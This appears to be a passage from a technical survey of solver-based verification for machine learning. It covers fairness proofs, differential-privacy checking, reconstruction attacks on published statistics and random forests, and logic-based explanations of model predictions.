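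h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃), h₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃), o = 0.2h₁ − h₂

and recommends hiring if o > 0. With a prime on every variable of the second copy, the two-copy query adds these constraints:

x₁ = x₁′, x₃ = x₃′, x₂ = 0, x₂′ = 1, and either (o > 0 and o′ ≤ 0) or (o ≤ 0 and o′ > 0)

One solution is an interview score of 1 with three years of experience. The woman's output is 0.12 and the man's is −0.48, so the network would hire her and reject him. There are only 30 such pairs, and checking them all shows that the network would hire the woman and reject the man in six. A real model may have trillions of possible inputs, too many to list.

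Standard robustness tools do not fit this question well. Local robustness concerns inputs close to a given one, and extending it to all applicants would mean proving that everyone gets the same decision. Kim and colleagues joined two copies of the network into one and ran α,β-CROWN on it. The verifier found violations in seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

### Small networks and many violations

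Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks, each with at most 300 hidden neurons, trained on data about bank customers, German borrowers and US census respondents. When they gave the two-copy query directly to the SMT solver Z3, it settled it for one network within the 30-hour limit.

The Fairify tool first divides the possible applicants into groups by ranges of feature values. Within each group, many neurons always output 0, so the tool can remove them without changing any decision. Z3 then has a much smaller network to analyse. If Z3 still runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that are *almost* always inactive. A proof then applies only to the reduced network, which the developer could deploy in place of the original.

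With these steps and a limit of 30 minutes per network, Fairify determined whether 19 of the 25 networks were fair. It did the same for three more in a rerun with an hour each. All 22 were unfair. Fairify proved fairness for some groups of applicants but not for any whole network.

One violation, found in about 21 seconds, involves two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. The network gives them different predictions, so it uses race directly. But few such people exist, and the query gives them the same weight as any other applicants. A single pair like this is enough to make a network "unfair", so readers can learn little from the yes-or-no answer about how often real people would suffer.

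Kim and colleagues therefore measure the share of possible inputs for which they can prove equal treatment. Their tool, FairQuant, uses bound propagation instead of an SMT solver. In the hiring example, it bounds the output for everyone with a score of 4 or 5 between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. All of them would be hired, so 12 of the 30 pairs are fair. The remaining scores are harder, so FairQuant splits them into smaller ranges and finds another six fair pairs at a score of 3.

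FairQuant found fairness violations in all 32 networks it was tested on, including Fairify's 25, and took at most about eight minutes per network. Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on the same 32 networks and found violations in only 20. The share of inputs that FairQuant proved fair ranged from 19 to 99.8 per cent.

The number of inputs seems to affect FairQuant's performance more than the number of neurons. The largest network had 10,000 hidden neurons but only six input features, which came from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. FairQuant took 101 seconds to classify 97.6 per cent of the possible inputs as fair and the other 2.4 per cent as unfair. For a census network with 128 neurons and 13 features, it took about four minutes and left 81 per cent undecided. These percentages count every combination of features equally, so the percentages for actual applicants could be quite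 different. Kim and colleagues say the method can also use a realistic population distribution.

Later tools extend this work but keep its limits. PyFair, from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), runs a network on a concrete input, records which case each step took, and then uses an SMT solver to find inputs that lead to other cases. It can prove fairness only by covering every case, and the number of cases grows too fast for this to be possible on most networks. *NNV3* (2026) reports proofs for 87 to 89 per cent of sampled people in census data, in under a second each, when only the protected attribute changes. The share fell when other features could also vary slightly. Speed matters less in the simplest version of this test, with one person and an attribute with two values, because anyone can run the model twice and compare the results. Proofs are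 most useful for claims about people who were not sampled.

Verification also does not fix an unfair model. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) makes this point in arguing for training methods that guarantee fairness from the start.

### When other features stand in for the protected one

The main objection is that a model can discriminate without using the protected attribute. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or owns a home. The model does not receive the applicant's ethnic group, so it automatically passes the two-copy test. Suppose also that 50 per cent of group A have high incomes and 40 per cent own homes, while in group B the figures are 30 and 20 per cent. If income and home ownership are independent within each group, the lender approves 70 per cent of group A and 44 per cent of group B.

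The two-copy test can also mislead when the model does receive the attribute. The census data have a "relationship" feature whose values include husband and wife. A query that changes only sex compares a husband with a woman still listed as a husband, which reveals little about how the model treats real women.

Biswas and Rajan partly remedy this by letting chosen features differ between the two people. One of their queries requires the same prediction for people of different races whatever their marital status, and another allows a small difference in a feature such as age. In two sets of these stricter queries, Fairify settled 21 and 22 of the 25 networks within an hour each, and every settled network again had a violation. Someone still has to choose which features may differ. If a lender lets income differ because it is correlated with race, the query will also flag a model that uses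 income only to judge whether people can repay.

Group fairness addresses the objection more directly, because it compares rates instead of individuals. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal approval rates:

Pr[M(X) = 1 | group A] = Pr[M(X) = 1 | group B]

An ordinary SAT solver can find one approved applicant but does not calculate what share of a group is approved. Stochastic SAT can calculate that share because it gives some variables a probability of being true. For the lender, the formula is (high income or home owner), and the solver adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy it, which gives 0.70 for group A and 0.44 for group B. The solver can also choose the values of other variables, so with several protected attributes it can search for the combination, such as older women, with the highest or lowest approval rate.

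Bishwamittra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel built their verifier Justicia on this idea. Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe several alternatives in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. FairSquare uses an SMT solver to fill the region of approved applicants with boxes, whose total probability bounds the approval rate more tightly as boxes are added. VeriFair samples applicants instead, which scales better but gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Boetius and colleagues (2025) apply branch and bound to neural networks, bounding the approval probability over smaller and smaller parts of the input space.

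All of these methods need a description of the population, and a proof is only as reliable as that description. If every home owner in the example also had a high income, the approval rates would be 50 and 30 per cent instead of 70 and 44.

Equal rates can hide discrimination too. A model that rejects some women because they are women, and the same proportion of men because they are men, satisfies demographic parity. Definitions of group fairness can also conflict. Vidal and Ferry cite results showing that when two groups have different true rates of, say, loan default, a model cannot in general have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for each group. A solver can test a model against each definition, but it cannot show which one should apply.

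Because of this objection, a proof of individual fairness does not establish that a model is fair, but each counterexample still proves that a protected attribute changed a decision. A company that wants to publish or sell a model would have the strongest evidence if it combined a check for individual fairness with a check for group fairness on a stated population.

### Proving that code is differentially private

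Differential privacy uses a number, ε, to limit how much one record can matter. A randomised computation A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 11 per cent. The limit is a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

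A hospital can publish the number of patients with a disease after adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from zero. Suppose the true count is 40 with Ann's record and 39 without it. For any r, adding noise r to 40 gives the same published number as adding r + 1 to 39. The densities at r and r + 1 differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so the release satisfies ε-differential privacy.

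This pairing turns a question about probabilities into a comparison of two ordinary runs, which a solver can handle. An automated prover searches for a rule that matches the noise in one run to the noise in the other so that the outputs agree, then checks that the total privacy loss stays within ε. Mistakes in the code can make such a proof impossible. For instance, if a program adds no noise when the count is zero, it always outputs 0. With one patient, it would almost never output 0, so no value of ε is large enough.

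*CheckDP* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) looks for both proofs and counterexamples. On standard benchmarks and some newer privacy mechanisms, it gave the right answer every time, within 70 seconds. Earlier tools that searched for counterexamples ran a program hundreds of thousands of times to estimate how its outputs were distributed, and could miss rare events. CheckDP analyses the code instead, and found subtle bugs that those tools missed. DPCheck, from *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020), combines the two approaches by running the program and using what it observes to build a simpler analysis of the program's privacy.

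If a proof shows that the training algorithm is differentially private, the developer can publish the weights themselves, because no later computation on them can weaken the guarantee. However, these tools have been shown to work only on individual privacy mechanisms, not on complete training programs for large networks.

The guarantee reduces accuracy because private training usually adds noise to every weight update, enough to protect any dataset the algorithm might receive. Calculations of the total privacy loss over many updates also tend to overestimate it, which leads to still more noise.

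### Leaving one person out of the training data

Drachsler-Cohen and her colleagues at the Technion in Israel verify the trained classifier instead. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023) consider services that show users only the predicted class. If that class stays the same no matter which single record the developer leaves out of the training data, it doesn't reveal whether any particular record was included.

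The obvious way to check this is to train one network on all the records, then another for each record with that record left out. For the census data, that means 32,562 networks. Training them took 45 to 52 hours on one GPU, and checking a single set of inputs on all of them took up to five more hours.

Their tool, Sphynx, trains only about 7 per cent of these networks. It uses the variation in each weight among them to predict an interval that should also contain the weight's value in all the untrained networks. The result is a single "hyper-network" with intervals in place of weights. A MILP solver can check it much like an ordinary network, with inequalities replacing the equations for each neuron's weighted sum.

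A classifier with one input x might compute the score wx − 0.8 and predict positive when the score is at least 0. If w lies between 1.9 and 2.1 in every network, then at x = 0.5 the score is between 0.15 and 0.25, so all the networks predict positive and no single record can affect the prediction. At x = 0.4 the score is between −0.04 and 0.04, so leaving out one record might change the prediction.

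Reshef and colleagues tested networks with 100 to 200 hidden neurons. Sphynx gave the same answer as full retraining in 93 per cent of cases. It reduced training to about three hours, and each check took around a second. Most of its errors were false alarms, in which the network was private but the intervals were too wide to prove it. The more serious error, declaring a leaking network private, occurred in 1.1 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 9 per cent for some combinations of network and test. Such errors are possible because Sphynx predicts the intervals from a sample, so its answer is very likely to be right but is not a strict proof.

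One of the tests combines privacy with fairness by checking that the prediction stays the same whatever the person's sex or age, and whichever single record is missing from the training data.

*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this approach to decide where noise is needed. Its system, LUCID, calculates a confidence limit for each class, above which every network trained without one record gives the same answer. Suppose the limit is 0.05. If two classes score 0.6 and 0.4, the difference of 0.2 is above the limit, so LUCID returns the predicted class. If they score 0.52 and 0.48, the difference is only 0.04, so LUCID chooses the answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the required privacy.

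To find the limits, LUCID groups similar networks into hyper-networks and encodes them for a MILP solver. When a group's intervals are too wide to give a useful limit, LUCID splits the group, as in branch and bound.

LUCID reduced accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average, even at ε = 0, the strictest setting. Training with noise everywhere reduced it by 12.7 per cent. However, LUCID protects only the people in one given dataset, while standard differential privacy holds for any dataset. LUCID's guarantee also covers only the predicted classes, so a hospital could use it to offer an online prediction service, but not to justify publishing the network's weights.

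### Reconstructing people from published statistics

Attackers can use the same solvers to breach privacy. Suppose an agency reports that three people live on a block, with a mean age of 30 and a median age of 30. The ages add up to 90 and the middle one is 30, so the youngest and oldest add up to 60. That leaves 31 possibilities in whole years. If the agency also reports that the oldest is 50, the ages must be 10, 30 and 50.

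Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, used a SAT solver to reconstruct individual records from census-style tables. All three worked at the US Census Bureau, which must keep individual answers confidential. The attacker represents each unknown age, sex or race with variables and turns each published figure into a constraint. Any solution is a population that fits the tables. The attacker can add a constraint that rules out that solution and run the solver again. If no other solution exists, the reconstruction is certain.

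Even a single published average can reveal private information. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that if two people live on a block and their mean age is 35, either can work out the other's age by subtracting their own from 70.

For larger tables, an attacker can give a solver whole-number variables that count how many times each possible record occurs. *DeSIA* (2025) describes this encoding, by Abowd and colleagues, as one of the two leading reconstruction attacks on fixed statistics. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* uses randomised optimisation instead of a solver to recover records and rank them by how likely they are to be real. A solver's advantage is that it can prove a record must be in the data.

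Garfinkel and colleagues propose adding noise to the published figures, but a little noise may not be enough. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* explains how to recover a secret yes-or-no answer for each person from noisy counts. The attacker requests counts for many random groups, writes each reply as a linear constraint that allows for some error, solves the resulting linear program and rounds each value to 0 or 1. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, such attacks succeeded against Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent them.

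### What a random forest reveals about its training data

A published model can leak its training data in a similar way. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, then vote on its class. The popular library scikit-learn stores how many training records of each class reached each point in every tree.

Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, treat these counts as published statistics. In their example with four training records, one tree shows that both records in the first class have the value 0 for two particular features. Another tree shows that exactly one record in the second class has the value 0 for one of those features. Each tree shows how many records fit a description but not which ones, so the hard part is matching records across trees.

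They give this task to a CP solver. Its variables are the features of each unknown record and the record's path through each tree. The constraints require each record's features to match its path, and the number of records at each endpoint to match the stored count.

The attack was tested on forests trained on 100 records each, drawn from datasets on reoffending, income and credit. When every tree used all the records, the solver reconstructed the whole training set without error from the deepest forests. With 100 trees, this took two to three minutes on average. But by default, scikit-learn trains each tree on a random sample in which some records are missing and others appear several times, so the solver must also infer how often each tree used each record. It still recovered most of the data, but usually reached the five-hour time limit. On the credit data, with 100 trees of unlimited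 depth, it found no solution in four runs out of five.

The attack also requires access to the full model, including the counts, and the experiments used simplified records with 15 to 22 yes-or-no features. Reconstructing a dataset this way is NP-hard, but Ferry and colleagues consider that a weak safeguard. In their tests without random sampling, the running time grew no faster than roughly the square of the number of records.

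*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) then attacked forests with noise in their counts. The solver looks for the dataset most likely to have produced the noisy counts. The table gives the share of feature values the solver got wrong for forests of ten trees, each five questions deep.

| Privacy setting | Reoffending data | Income data | Credit data |
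|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 29% | 31% | 32% |
| ε = 1 | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| ε = 5 | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| ε = 10 | 6% | 13% | 16% |
| ε = 30 | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Random guessing | 21% | 25% | 26% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack did worse than guessing, but that much noise often left the forest no more accurate than always predicting the more common class. Most forests that beat this baseline leaked information, and the few exceptions usually had either one tree or 30.

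These results are consistent with the theory of differential privacy. A setting of ε = 5 is common in practice, but it lets one record change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 148. The comparison with random guessing also makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because someone who knows that most people in the data have a certain feature could guess better than at random without seeing the forest. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* compares its attack with guesses based on the general population, which is a fairer test of what the published figures reveal about individuals.

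Developers should not publish a forest's training counts by default, and they should consider how large a stated ε is before relying on it. Gorgé and colleagues recommend attacking a model before releasing it. A successful attack is a good reason not to release the model, but a failed one may only mean that the solver ran out of time.

Checking fairness can conflict with protecting privacy. Fairify requires a model's weights, and regulations increasingly call for models that outsiders can inspect, but full access also makes the attack on random forests possible. A developer could reduce this conflict by giving the complete model to an auditor bound to secrecy and offering the public only its predictions.

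## The case for explanations with logical guarantees

A person who sees a model's prediction may want the reason for it, and a bank or hospital may have to give one. The best-known explanation tools work by sampling. LIME makes small changes to an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. SHAP scores each feature by how much its value shifts the model's average output. Anchors looks for a short rule, such as "income between 50,000 and 70,000", that almost always leads to the same prediction. João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and their colleagues argue that these tools can mislead, and that in high-stakes uses an explanation must follow logically from the model.

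Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, give the example of Clive, whose bank refuses him a loan and explains that he is between 30 and 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. The same bank has just given his friend Bessie a loan, with the same explanation. The paper cites experiments in which conflicts like this occurred in up to 99.7 per cent of cases, though that is the top of the range and not a typical figure. It also points out that sampling tools need data that resemble real inputs, which a company may not have for a model already in use.

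Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, checked whether the pixels that Anchors selects guarantee the prediction. The pixels did so in 25 per cent of cases for MNIST (handwritten digits), 17 per cent for GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 3 per cent for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects). Anchors is designed for high probability rather than certainty, so it may still have met its own standard, but it would usually have been wrong to treat the selected pixels as a guarantee.

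### Two kinds of explanation

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and at least one of low debt or a job. This recasts the earlier prime implicant example as a loan decision. The applicant has all three, and the model approves. We write v for the applicant's values and κ(x) for the model's decision on any input x.

An abductive explanation, or AXp, answers the question "why?". It is a set X of features that guarantees the decision:

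for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers the question "why not something else?". It is a set Y of features whose change can alter the decision:

for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

In both cases, the set must also be irreducible, meaning that it no longer meets the condition if any feature is removed. The applicant has two AXps, {income, debt} and {income, employed}. The two CXps are {income}, because a low income is enough for a refusal, and {debt, employed}, because the applicant would have to lose both advantages to be refused.

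An AXp starts from one applicant but holds for everyone who shares the listed values. If Clive's age and income had been an AXp for his refusal, the bank would also have refused Bessie, who shares both.

The simplest way to find an AXp is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For each feature, a solver searches for a refused applicant who shares all the values that are still fixed:

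1. Free income, with debt and employment fixed. The solver finds a refusal, for someone with a low income, so income stays in the explanation.
2. Free debt, with income and employment fixed. No refusal exists, so debt drops out.
3. Free employment too, with only income fixed. The solver finds a refusal, for someone with high debt and no job, so employment stays.

The result is {income, employed}. One pass is enough because freeing more features only makes a refusal easier to find. Income failed its test when the other two features were fixed, so it would also fail with fewer features fixed. If the algorithm had tested employment before debt, it would have returned {income, debt}.

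To find a CXp, the algorithm starts with every feature free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one if a refusal would still be possible. A refusal is still possible with income fixed, but fixing either debt or employment as well rules it out, so the CXp is {debt, employed}. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev mention other algorithms that test features in groups, but in the worst case the number of solver calls still grows in proportion to the number of features.

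The two families of explanations determine each other. Every AXp must share at least one feature with every CXp. If an AXp contained neither debt nor employment, for example, both could change and the applicant could lose the loan. A set that shares a member with every set in a family is a hitting set of that family. The irreducible hitting sets of {income} and {debt, employed} are {income, debt} and {income, employed}, which are the AXps. Likewise, the irreducible hitting sets of the AXps are the CXps.

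This duality lets a program list all the explanations. A SAT solver picks a set of features to fix. If fixing them guarantees the decision, the deletion algorithm reduces the set to an AXp, and later sets must not contain that whole AXp. Otherwise the free features contain a CXp, and later sets must include at least one of its features. The search ends when no set meets all these constraints. For the loan model, that happens after four sets, one for each explanation.

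The full list can also reveal how a decision depends on a protected attribute. The fairness test that changes only a person's sex checks whether {sex} is a CXp. If it is, then by duality every AXp for that decision contains sex. If sex appears in only some of the AXps, changing it alone does not alter the decision, but changing it together with other features can. Deciding whether a feature appears in any AXp is harder than finding one AXp. For random forests, *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that a method using repeated SAT calls is orders of magnitude faster than one that encodes the whole question at once.

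### Explanations as conflicts between constraints

Solver developers had most of these algorithms before anyone used them to explain models. Someone who gives a solver contradictory constraints usually wants to know which ones clash. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is an irreducible set of clashing constraints. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is an irreducible set of constraints whose removal ends the contradiction.

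To explain the loan approval, the user writes the model's rule and "the loan is refused" as hard constraints, which must hold, and the applicant's three values as soft constraints, which the solver may drop. Together, the hard and soft constraints are contradictory because the model approves this applicant. Each MUS of the soft constraints is an AXp, and each MCS is a CXp, so an explanation tool can reuse existing algorithms to find both. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the deletion algorithm to work on linear programs in the early 1990s, and the duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems.

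The model must still be written as constraints. For a random forest, each test in a tree, such as "income above 50,000", becomes a true/false variable. Clauses connect these variables to the endpoint an input reaches in each tree, which determines the tree's vote. Further clauses count the votes, much as in the encoding of binarised networks. The solver then looks for an input that has the fixed values but that the forest assigns to another class.

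Boosted trees add up scores instead of votes. Two small trees can express the loan rule, if the model approves when the total is above 0:

- The first tree gives 2 for a high income and −2 for a low one.
- The second tree gives 1 for low debt. If debt is high, it gives −1 to people with a job and −3 to people without one.

To test a set of features, a MaxSAT solver fixes them and finds the lowest possible total. With income and employment fixed, the lowest total is 2 − 1 = 1, so approval is certain. With only income fixed, it is 2 − 3 = −1, so a refusal is possible. A MaxSAT solver is a SAT solver that can also optimise. It must satisfy every hard clause while maximising the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. The hard clauses describe the trees, and the weights come from the scores.

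### Easy and hard models

For some models, finding an AXp does not require a solver. The loan model is monotonic, since a better value never hurts an applicant. To test whether {income, employed} is sufficient, a program can set debt to its worst value and run the model once. For a decision tree, it can check whether every path to a different decision conflicts with at least one of the fixed values, in which case those values are sufficient. Both procedures take polynomial time, and so does finding an AXp for a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up separate evidence from each feature.

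Finding the AXp with the fewest features is NP-hard even for decision trees. The extra computation may not be worth it, since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say that in experiments the smallest explanations were not much shorter than other irreducible ones.

Finding AXps for random forests, boosted trees and decision lists (chains of if-then rules) is hard in theory but often manageable in practice. For random forests, checking whether a set of features is an AXp combines two hard problems. The solver must show that no counterexample exists when the set's features are fixed, and that one exists when any of them is freed. Yet Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that solvers found AXps for large forests faster than Anchors found its rules, which come with no guarantee. The two authors found no efficient method for neural networks or Bayesian networks.

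### The dispute over Shapley values

Many users want a ranking of features instead of a set. SHAP scores each feature using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. Here the members are features, and a group's worth is the model's average output when its features have their actual values and the others vary. A feature's score is the average change in worth when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the features could join.

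A model with two yes/no features, a and b, shows how this can go wrong. It outputs 1 whenever a = 1. When a = 0, it outputs 4 if b = 0 and 0 if b = 1. The input to explain has a = 1 and b = 1, so the output is 1. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 1.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only a is known, 0.5 when only b is known, and 1 when both are known.

- If a joins first, it changes the average from 1.5 to 1, a contribution of −0.5. Then b contributes 0.
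- If b joins first, it changes the average from 1.5 to 0.5, a contribution of −1. Then a contributes 0.5.

The scores are therefore 0 for a and −0.5 for b. But a = 1 guarantees the output on its own, so {a} is the only AXp, and changing b alone does not change the output. Someone who used the scores to decide which feature mattered would wrongly choose b. The score of 0 for a depends on the number 4, but b has a non-zero score whenever the model's two outputs for a = 0 differ.

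A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores correctly answer a different question, namely how to divide among the features the difference between this output and the average. Here they add up to that difference, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If a is unknown, knowing b does change the model's expected output. The example also does not show how often such reversals occur in practice. For the loan model, with all inputs equally likely, SHAP gives income about 0.46 and the other two features about 0.08 each, which agrees with income appearing in every AXp.

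Marques-Silva accepts part of this defence. He faults the way SHAP measures the worth of a group of features, not Shapley values themselves. He describes a newer score that keeps Shapley's averaging but gives a group a worth of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, feature a scores 1 and feature b scores 0. For the loan, income scores 2/3, and debt and employment score 1/6 each. The idea comes from measures of voting power, in which a party has influence if its votes can turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

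The practical tool for computing these scores is fast because it checks groups of features against samples of the model's behaviour rather than against its logic. However, a group that determines the prediction in every sample may fail to do so on an unseen input, so although the tool corrects the definition of the scores, it does not provide a logical guarantee.

### Neural networks

Computing an AXp for a neural network takes many verification queries, because the deletion algorithm makes one for each feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit. The queries are also harder than those for local robustness, since each free pixel can take any value from black to white. Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva published the first experiments in 2019, and Marques-Silva sees "no observable improvements since then" for plain AXps, which hold for every possible input.

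That verdict is slightly too harsh. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, compute the same explanations as the 2019 method but use quick limits on each neuron to avoid many solver calls. In their example, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score of A = h₁ + h₂, score of B = h₁ − h₂

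At x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, class A scores 1.4 and class B scores 0.4. With x₂ free, A's score stays between 1.1 and 1.7 and B's between 0.4 and 1.0. A always scores higher, so the explanation can omit x₂ without a solver call. With x₁ free as well, the ranges overlap and a MILP solver is needed. It finds inputs where A does not score higher, so the explanation is x₁ = 0.7. Even when the ranges are not enough to answer a query, they often leave the solver fewer ReLUs to split.

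For a network with six layers of eight neurons, this reduced the average time per MNIST digit from about 7.6 minutes to 2.1. The largest reduction was 89 per cent, on a network for smaller images of digits, but the method was slower than the original on some of the smallest networks. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits the range of a feature into parts and simplifies the network for each part, which reduced the time by up to 40 per cent on deeper networks. Plain AXps have therefore become faster to compute, but the networks of Gomes and colleagues have at most about a hundred neurons.

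To explain larger networks, most researchers now use a weaker guarantee. A distance-restricted AXp guarantees the prediction only if each free pixel stays within a small distance ε of its original value. This is local robustness with some pixels fixed. If the network is already robust within ε of the original image, no pixel needs to be fixed and the explanation is empty.

Bassan and colleagues also shrink the network by merging neurons that behave alike. They give each merged neuron a range wide enough to cover the originals, so any explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the full one. In one of their examples, fixing one of three inputs gives scores of 4 to 28 for one class and 17 to 59 for the other. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show whether that input is sufficient. After the program splits one neuron off again, the ranges narrow to 8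 to 22 and 37 to 55. They no longer overlap, which proves that the one input is sufficient.

This reduced the average time per picture from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 31 to 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB. When Bassan and colleagues stopped both methods after 100 seconds on MNIST, their method's explanations had an average of 204 pixels left, compared with 409 for the standard method. If it runs to the end, their method finds the same irreducible explanation as the deletion algorithm.

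*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and other institutions, frees several pixels at once instead of testing them one by one. Features that are safe to drop individually may not be safe to drop together. In the loan example, the deletion algorithm could drop either debt or employment, but not both. To account for this, FAME uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate how much each free pixel could help a rival class. Suppose the predicted class has a lead of 10, and three pixels could reduce it by at most 2, 3 and 7. FAME can free the first two together, because 2 + 3 is less than 10, but not all three. It then recalculates the bounds for the remaining pixels, which often allows it to free more.

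The table compares the average number of features in an explanation and the average time for FAME and VeriX+, a leading tool that relies on the verifier Marabou. In the last column, VeriX+ removes any unnecessary features left in FAME's result.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
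| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and produced shorter explanations on three. On its own, however, it can keep unnecessary pixels because its bounds are too loose to prove that those pixels can be freed.

Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a deeper network, a CIFAR-10 ResNet from the verification competition, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main phase took about 32 minutes per picture and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average. They report that the complete procedure freed an average of only 241, and do not explain the difference. By either figure, more than half of the picture remains in the explanation, and the guarantee covers changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range.

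### Ranges and formulas

An AXp can also be too narrow to be useful, because it applies only to inputs with exactly the same values. In the small network of Gomes and colleagues, the explanation x₁ = 0.7 does not cover an input with x₁ = 0.69, even though the network predicts class A whenever x₁ is above 0.5, because x₂ never exceeds 0.5. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, widen explanations into ranges like this one. Widening one feature's range as far as possible can leave little room for the others, so their better method limits how far some features' ranges can widen at first. It covered up to 72.6 per cent more inputs than a simpler version and took about 56 per cent longer.

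A formula can be more general than a list of separate ranges. The same network predicts A exactly when x₁ > x₂, which no such list can express. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, extract such formulas from an SMT solver's proof that the input cannot belong to another class. The technique, Craig interpolation, finds a condition on the inputs that is less restrictive than their exact values but still sufficient for the proof. It needs one proof per explanation instead of a query for every pixel.

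To make that proof easier, Kolárik and colleagues can fix chosen ReLUs in the on or off state they have for the original input and add the conditions for those states to the explanation. This let them explain fully connected networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons, while an earlier version without this step ran out of time at four layers or fewer. The guarantee can extend beyond small changes to the original input. However, the formulas can take up megabytes, which makes them hard to read.

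### Long lists, impossible inputs and many right answers

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that the length of these explanations is a problem. One remedy is to accept a high probability instead of certainty. If every combination of debt and employment is equally likely, a high income alone leads to approval in three cases out of four, so {income} would be an explanation at a 75 per cent threshold. But probabilities are much harder to compute. Fixing one more feature can also make the prediction *less* likely, so a single pass of the deletion algorithm no longer ensures that the result is irreducible. The remedy also makes logical explanations more like those of Anchors, the method they were meant to improve on.

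Plain AXps also cover inputs that could never occur. Suppose everyone with a high income has a job. Then {income} is enough to guarantee approval for every real applicant, but the AXps still include debt or employment, because the solver also checks applicants with high income, high debt and no job. The guarantee is true, but the explanation is longer than necessary. If the user adds the constraint "high income implies employed", the solver returns {income}. However, someone has to know such constraints, and a false one would make the guarantee false for some real people.

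Another concern is that a decision can have several correct explanations. A bank could truthfully tell the loan applicant that income and employment were decisive, or that income and low debt were. The bank can influence which explanation it gives by choosing the order in which the algorithm tests features. If sex appears in some AXps but not all, the bank can always give one that leaves it out.

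A decision may have too many AXps for an auditor to review. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 AXps, one for each choice of 10. Asking whether a particular feature appears in *any* AXp is therefore more useful than getting a single explanation or the complete list. Refused applicants may learn more from a CXp, which contains features they could change to get a different decision. A CXp alone does not specify how large the change must be, but the solver also finds a concrete input with the other decision, which can serve as an example.

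### Few tests with people

Few experiments have examined whether logical explanations help the people who receive them. Developers mostly measure how many features an explanation contains, how long it takes to compute and how many inputs it covers. Boumazouza and colleagues, for instance, treat a smaller explanation as strictly better if it is still sufficient. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev support short explanations by citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how many items people can hold in mind, but that paper did not test explanations of models. Kolárik and colleagues argue that their huge formulas remain interpretable because a program can derive an illustrative picture from one in seconds, but they did not test whether users understand a model better after seeing the picture.

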